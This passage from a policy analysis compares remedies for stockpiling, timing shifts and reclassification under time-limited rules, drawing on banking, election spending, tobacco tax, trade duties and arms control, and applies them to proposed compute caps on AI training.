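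But the developer keeps the model it has already trained, and a larger stockpile barely lengthens the wait. A developer with 100,000 chips would have done ten times as much computation but would wait only 26 days longer. A developer that expects to lose most of a year either way has a strong incentive to train as much as it can beforehand.

### Averages instead of year-end snapshots

The best-documented reform of a measurement window concerns the largest banks, whose capital surcharge has depended mainly on their balance sheets on one day of the year. In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee called window-dressing, or shrinking temporarily for that day, "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report averages over the year instead. It considered averages of daily, month-end and quarter-end values. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document*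 (2024), the Committee saw benefits in daily values because they would remove the incentive to window-dress.

The choice matters a good deal. Suppose a bank wants to keep its score below a threshold of 230. Its score is normally 240, but the bank can push it down to 225 for three days at a time.

| What the regulator uses | Score if the bank dips only at year-end | Score if the bank dips at every month-end |
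|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 225 | 225 |
| Average of quarter-end values | 236.3 | 225 |
| Average of month-end values | 238.8 | 225 |
| Average of daily values | 239.9 | 238.5 |

Any average defeats a single dip in December, but only the daily average defeats a bank that is willing to dip every month.

The Basel Committee reviewed this work in May 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026) and published its final amendments on 16 October. Its decisions have no legal force, so national regulators still have to adopt them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has proposed using averages for certain indicators that it now measures on a single date. It also proposed reducing "cliff effects", so that a bank just above a threshold would gain less by slipping below it. By 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to make its surcharge rules final, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel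 III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

It is too early to measure the effect on banks' scores, but an older rule allows a comparison. Banks must also keep their capital above a minimum share of their total assets. For years many European banks reported this leverage ratio as of the last day of the quarter, while large American banks used daily averages. In 2015 the economist Benjamin Munyan estimated that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at every quarter-end, and he attributed this mainly to the European reporting rule. European and American banks differ in other ways, but this is fairly strong evidence that banks shift less activity around reporting dates when a rule uses averages.

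GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade associations for financial firms, objected that the Basel proposal was not founded on robust evidence of window-dressing. The studies of year-end dips make that hard to accept, although estimates of the dips' size vary. *Risk.net*'s *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests a better objection, which is that the change could reduce banks' capacity to lend and trade, even if it also calms the repo market at year-end. A bank that can no longer shrink for a few days has to hold more capital or stay smaller all year.

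An average suits the banks' surcharge, which depends on how large a bank usually is, but it would suit a limit on chips less well. A cap on the average number of chips in use over a calendar year is a FLOP budget in different units. A developer allowed an average of 10,000 chips could use none for nine months, then rent 40,000 for three months and complete a large training run. A regulator worried about how large a model someone can train would do better to measure the peak number of chips in use.

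### Limits that apply all year

Regulators can also deal with activity just outside a window by leaving no gap between windows. In *Regulating political party spending year-round*, published in January 2026, Bob Posner, a former chief executive of the Electoral Commission, proposes abolishing regulated periods for British parties. He argues that the major parties may be spending millions on campaigning outside these periods, with no limit or disclosure, and that the periods may encourage parties to start early. Under his plan, the rules would become stricter as an election approached, and parties would report their spending perhaps every quarter.

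Posner acknowledges that the idea is old. The Electoral Commission proposed it in 2004. Sir Hayden Phillips backed it in 2007 after reviewing party funding, as did the Committee on Standards in Public Life in 2011. In 2026 Spotlight on Corruption asked ministers to include yearly limits in the Representation of the People Bill, the government's electoral reform bill. The campaign groups Fair Vote UK and Who Targets Me have also called for year-round rules.

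Posner says year-round rules would be workable because the parties and the Electoral Commission already have the data and systems. That is plausible for large parties, which have professional staff, but less convincing for charities, some of which struggled to work out which of their activities counted in 2017. The Commission told Parliament in February 2026 that it would be worth starting to examine how to regulate the years between elections, mainly because foreign influence operations can begin long before a vote. But it warned against overburdening non-party campaigners.

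Free speech is a more serious objection. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both free expression and free elections, and Spotlight on Corruption weighs the second against the first. In *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may need to restrict speech before or during an election in ways that would not normally be acceptable, but it still ruled against a British law that stopped campaigners from spending more than £5 to promote or oppose a candidate. A government would find it harder to use the special needs of an election to justify a limit that applied three years before the vote, and Ontario lost the *Working Families* case over a limit of only twelve months. Spotlight on Corruption replies that parties could still keep voters informed if the limit were set at a reasonable level.

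A yearly limit could also be looser than the present one. If the £34 million limit had applied to each calendar year, a party could have spent £34 million between July and December 2023 and another £34 million before the election of 4 July 2024, for a total of £68 million in roughly the period the existing limit covered. Tighter limits close to the election, as Posner suggests, or a rolling window would reduce this problem.

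Posner cites Australia as a country moving to this model, with spending limits due to start in July 2026. The government later delayed them to January 2027, so there are no results yet. A permanent compute limit would give AI developers only one start date to prepare for, whereas a series of temporary limits would give them a new reason to rush each time. But a permanent limit restricts useful work for longer, and lawmakers may be unwilling to pass one.

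### Counting goods when people use them

British parties must count the cost of leaflets in the period when they hand them out, so printing them early gains nothing. This is the most direct answer to stockpiling, but there are no comparable records from a period without the rule to show how much stockpiling it prevents. The rule requires campaigners to keep records of old purchases and to split the cost of anything they use both before and after the start date.

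The same principle, applied to computation, would count the training compute of any model a developer uses during the window. The developer in the example could not use its stockpiled model, because the model's 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take up more than twelve years of allowances. Customers who already relied on the model would lose access to it. Spreading the total over three years, as an accountant might spread the cost of a machine, would still put the developer at four times the cap each year.

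A less strict version would count a model as the amount of compute needed to replace it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the model would count as 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.26 × 10²⁴ after two. The developer could start using it after about thirteen months, which is when a competitor could train an equally good model within the cap. However, the regulator would have to choose a rate of progress, and published estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold a year.

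### Taxes on stocks already held

When the United States raised its federal tax on cigarettes from 39 cents to about $1.01 a pack on 1 April 2009, Congress also imposed a floor stocks tax, which covered the packs that traders already had in stock. Anyone holding cigarettes for sale that day owed the difference between the old and new rates, minus a credit of up to $500 to spare small shops. A shop with 5,000 packs would have owed about $3,080, or $2,580 after the credit. The main practical drawback of a floor stocks tax is that every trader has to count stock on the same day.

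The tax removes the benefit of buying early, since a stored pack is taxed the same as a new one. Even the possibility of such a tax discourages stockpiling. In the earlier example, storing a usable unit for a year cost an extra 57. A buyer who expected a 50% chance of a tax on stocks would need the limit to add 114 to the price, rather than 57, to break even.

Households can still stockpile, because the tax applies only to goods held for sale. In 2001 the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi found that cigarette sales in American states rose after a tax increase passed but before it took effect.

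The 2009 law dealt with stockpiling by traders but left a much bigger loophole, which led to large-scale relabelling of roll-your-own tobacco as pipe tobacco. The law taxed roll-your-own tobacco at $24.78 a pound but pipe tobacco at only $2.83, although the two can be very similar. The US Government Accountability Office found that monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds in January 2009 to more than 3 million in September 2011, while sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000.

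A compute law could work like the tax by counting stored models against their owners' allowances. If it deducted 5% of a model's original training compute each year, the developer in the example would lose 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 63% of its yearly allowance. Customers could keep the model, unlike under a rule that counts models when they are used. Developers would also have a reason to describe an old model as retired, or as several smaller ones.

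### Limits on what firms release before a duty rise

British tobacco manufacturers owe duty when they release goods from a factory or tax-free warehouse for sale in the UK, so they can save money by releasing several months' supply just before the rate goes up. The Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 allows officials to refuse releases above a reasonable quantity for up to three months at a time, and officials have used such limits on tobacco before Budgets. Nobody knows how much manufacturers would have released without the limits, so duty records alone aren't enough to judge how well they work.

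Officials need some idea of what quantity is reasonable, and past releases are the obvious guide. Manufacturers who know this can release more in ordinary months to obtain a larger quota later. The ratchet effect describes this incentive to inflate a baseline. The limits also restrict firms that need extra stock for an innocent reason, such as launching a new product.

Governments negotiating a compute treaty could agree on a temporary limit of this kind for the months before the treaty takes effect. Setting it at each developer's recent rate of computation would accomplish little, because at that rate the largest developers could use many years' worth of their treaty allowance in a few months. The temporary limit would therefore have to be close to the final one, but developers would then rush to do their computation before the temporary limit took effect.

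### Duties that reach back 90 days

American companies can ask their government for extra duties on imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. The investigation is public and takes months, so importers have time to stockpile goods before the duties begin. If imports surge, the Commerce Department can apply the duties to goods that arrived up to 90 days before its preliminary decision. It normally requires an increase of at least 15% over a comparable earlier period, so importers whose purchases are steady are unlikely to owe these backdated duties.

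A separate body, the International Trade Commission, must also find that the surge would seriously undermine the new duties, and it seldom does. In its 2012 decision on Chinese solar cells, it declined to make that finding, so the duties were not backdated. Importers who know this record may not take the threat very seriously. If they put the chance of a backdated duty at one in ten, the limit in the earlier example would have to add 63 instead of 57 to make buying early worthwhile, so the threat would barely deter them.

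The 15% test would work badly for computation. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, so ordinary growth from one quarter to the next would be about 50%. A regulator would have to compare each developer's growth with a forecast, and developers would dispute the forecast.

### Rules that take effect at once

A government can also limit stockpiling by giving little or no notice. British governments have often raised tobacco duty at 6 p.m. on the day they announced it. American officials restricted Nvidia's H20 chips with similarly little notice in April 2025, and Chinese buyers received only several months' supply. Controls on high-bandwidth memory came with a month's notice, and China obtained enough beforehand for about a year of Huawei's production. The products and buyers differed, but the two cases suggest that a sudden start reduces stockpiling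 without preventing it.

Keeping a rule secret until it takes effect can leave sellers with unsold goods they have to write off, as Nvidia did. It also makes for a worse rule, because officials can't ask the industry whether it will work, and companies have no time to set up the checks it requires.

Surprise is mainly an option for agencies that already have the power to act. A legislature has to debate a compute cap in public, and governments usually take months or years to ratify a treaty. A sudden start would also catch some developers in the middle of a training run, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to let them finish it.

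### The argument over retroactivity

Lawmakers who can't keep a limit secret can backdate it, as Victoria did by about two months with its new donation caps. The main argument against backdating is that people can't follow a law that doesn't yet exist. A backdated limit on chips would hurt someone who bought them last year for ordinary reasons as well as someone who was trying to beat the rule. If governments backdate laws often, businesses also have to worry that future laws will apply to decisions they make now.

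Retroactive changes can be harsh on people who relied on the old law, as an American estate tax case shows. In December 1986 an executor, Jerry Carlton, bought shares for $11.2 million and sold them two days later to the company's employee share plan for $10.6 million. He did this only because a new law gave estates a deduction for such sales, which cut the estate's tax by $2.5 million. A year later, Congress retroactively limited the deduction to shares the deceased had owned. The estate then owed the $2.5 million, and it had also lost more than $600,000 on the shares.

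The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1994. It held that Congress had a legitimate reason, since the deduction was costing far more than intended, and that Congress had acted promptly and made the change retroactive for only a modest period. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but wrote that applying a tax change to transactions made more than a year before the session in which Congress passed it would raise serious constitutional questions.

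The case for backdating is that advance notice lets the people with the best advice and the most cash profit from defeating the law's purpose, which harms the public. Backdating only to the day of the announcement answers much of the objection that people are taken by surprise, because anyone who acts after that day has been warned. But people often act before any announcement because they expect a change, as executives did in late 1992, ahead of the tax rise that Congress backdated to January 1993.

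A compute law could avoid part of the dispute by counting past computation without punishing it. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could not make a past training run a crime if it was legal at the time. It could more easily count that run towards a limit on what the developer may do next, much as the European Commission adds older computation to a model's total. Developers who have followed a public debate about a cap also have a weaker claim to have relied on the old law than an executor who trusted a statute. But a developer that loses the use of a model worth billions of dollars may well sue anyway.

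### Look-back proposals for AI models

Casper and colleagues propose a narrower look-back rule, which would count a developer's own open releases from roughly the six months before a project began. Their definition of a developer includes companies in formal partnership, so partners couldn't avoid the rule by having one publish a model for another to finish.

A developer could get around this rule by waiting six months, but a published model would lose about 68% of its value in that time if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At the slower twofold rate it would lose only 29%, and the developer might decide to wait. The proposal is simple to administer because public releases have known dates, but a project's starting date is much easier to manipulate. Casper and colleagues would also require itemised accounts that an auditor could check, which might help to establish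 when work really began.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest the 15% test to deal with developers relabelling training as fine-tuning. The test applies to the total amount of fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large job into small ones. They designed it for the American executive order, since revoked, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

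Fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the original model's compute is exempt because regulators could not track every modified model. More than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were available on one website in late 2024. For a model at the American threshold, fine-tuning beyond 15% would cost over $15 million, so the rule would apply only to large organisations. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have been more lenient. It would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model only if the original was above 10²⁶ FLOP and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

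Developers could still gain by staying just under 15%. A developer that trained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 14% would have used about 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP without passing the threshold. A small amount of fine-tuning isn't always harmless, either. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 1% or less of the original compute. Under a yearly cap, defining the exemption as a share of the cap would be safer. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, 15% would allow about four days of fine-tuning on 10,000 chips, however large the developer's old models were.

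Neither proposal has taken effect as law, so the evidence for both comes from calculations and experiments on models, and no one has observed how developers respond.

### Declaring existing chips

A treaty that limits new chips will accomplish little if countries can hide old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control when governments declare them on joining the treaty. Inspectors would then monitor the declared chips and search for any others. If they could also track every new chip from the factory, they would have to find hidden stocks only once.

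The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their stocks within 30 days of joining. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. The rule worked well for governments that declared their stocks honestly. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

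Accounting for every chip would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million are counted in a total for China, and about 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If countries failed to declare 1% of all the chips, and the undeclared chips were as fast as those in the worked example, they could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half.

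How honestly owners declare their chips depends partly on how governments use the declarations. Owners have a reason to hide chips if declaring them leads to restrictions, and to exaggerate if a larger declared stock brings a larger quota. The burden of declaring is a smaller problem. When the UK government planned to make new political parties declare their assets, it noted that existing parties already reported similar information in their annual accounts. Large chip owners also keep accounts, though these don't always include the chips' locations.

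### Limiting capacity instead of computation

A limit on computing speed, or on the number of chips in operation, gives developers no allowance to save up. The yearly cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in the worked example equals the output of about 800 chips running continuously. If the rule instead limited developers to 800 chips at a time, a developer with 10,000 chips would have to switch off 9,200 and could no longer do a year's permitted computation in 29 days.

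Inspectors would also have an easier job. They can check that a chip has no power without knowing anything about the developer's software, but to enforce a training budget they must decide which computation counts as training. Koopmanschap and Barten consider switching chips off, and if necessary closing the whole site, a reliable last resort when inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles.

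Those obstacles would be considerable, because a capacity limit on all of a developer's chips would also restrict how much it could serve customers. Exempting the chips that serve customers would bring back the problem of classification. The American rule on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, limits capacity in roughly this way but is too recent to have produced useful evidence.

A capacity limit also doesn't restrict models that developers finish before it begins. If it covers existing chips, developers have no reason to stockpile chips for use while it applies, but they still have a strong reason to run their machines as hard as they can until the start date. Lawmakers concerned about that rush would have to combine the limit with a rule on existing models.

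### Which remedy addresses which behaviour

In the table, "evidence" marks effects observed in practice, mostly outside AI, and "reasoning" marks effects that follow from how the rule works but that nobody has measured.

| Remedy | Stockpiling | Timing shift | Reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | Little effect (reasoning) | Reduces it (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
| Daily averages | No effect (reasoning) | Reduces it (evidence from bank leverage rules) | No effect (reasoning) |
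| Year-round limits | Reduce it after the first start date (reasoning) | Reduce it, except at the turn of the year (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
| Counting goods when used | Reduces it (reasoning) | Prevents gains from late payment (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
| Taxes on existing stocks | Remove traders' gain, but not households' (reasoning) | No effect on untaxed activity (reasoning) | Don't prevent it (evidence from pipe tobacco) |
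| Limits on early release | Reduce it (reasoning) | Reduce it (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
| Duties reaching back 90 days | Weak deterrent if officials rarely apply them (reasoning) | Same as for stockpiling (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
| Immediate start | Cuts it short (evidence from chip exports) | Cuts it short (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
| Backdating | Reduces it if the date precedes the rush (reasoning) | Fails if people act before that date (evidence from share options) | No effect (reasoning) |
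| Counting a developer's recent open releases | Little effect beyond six months (reasoning) | Makes waiting costly (reasoning) | Reduces it (reasoning) |
| Counting fine-tuning above 15% | No effect (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) | Reduces it (reasoning) |
| Declarations of existing chips | Bring declared stocks under control (evidence from chemical weapons) | No effect (reasoning) | No effect (reasoning) |
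| Capacity limits | Cover existing chips, but not trained models (reasoning) | Prevent it (reasoning) | Reduce it if they cover all uses (reasoning) |
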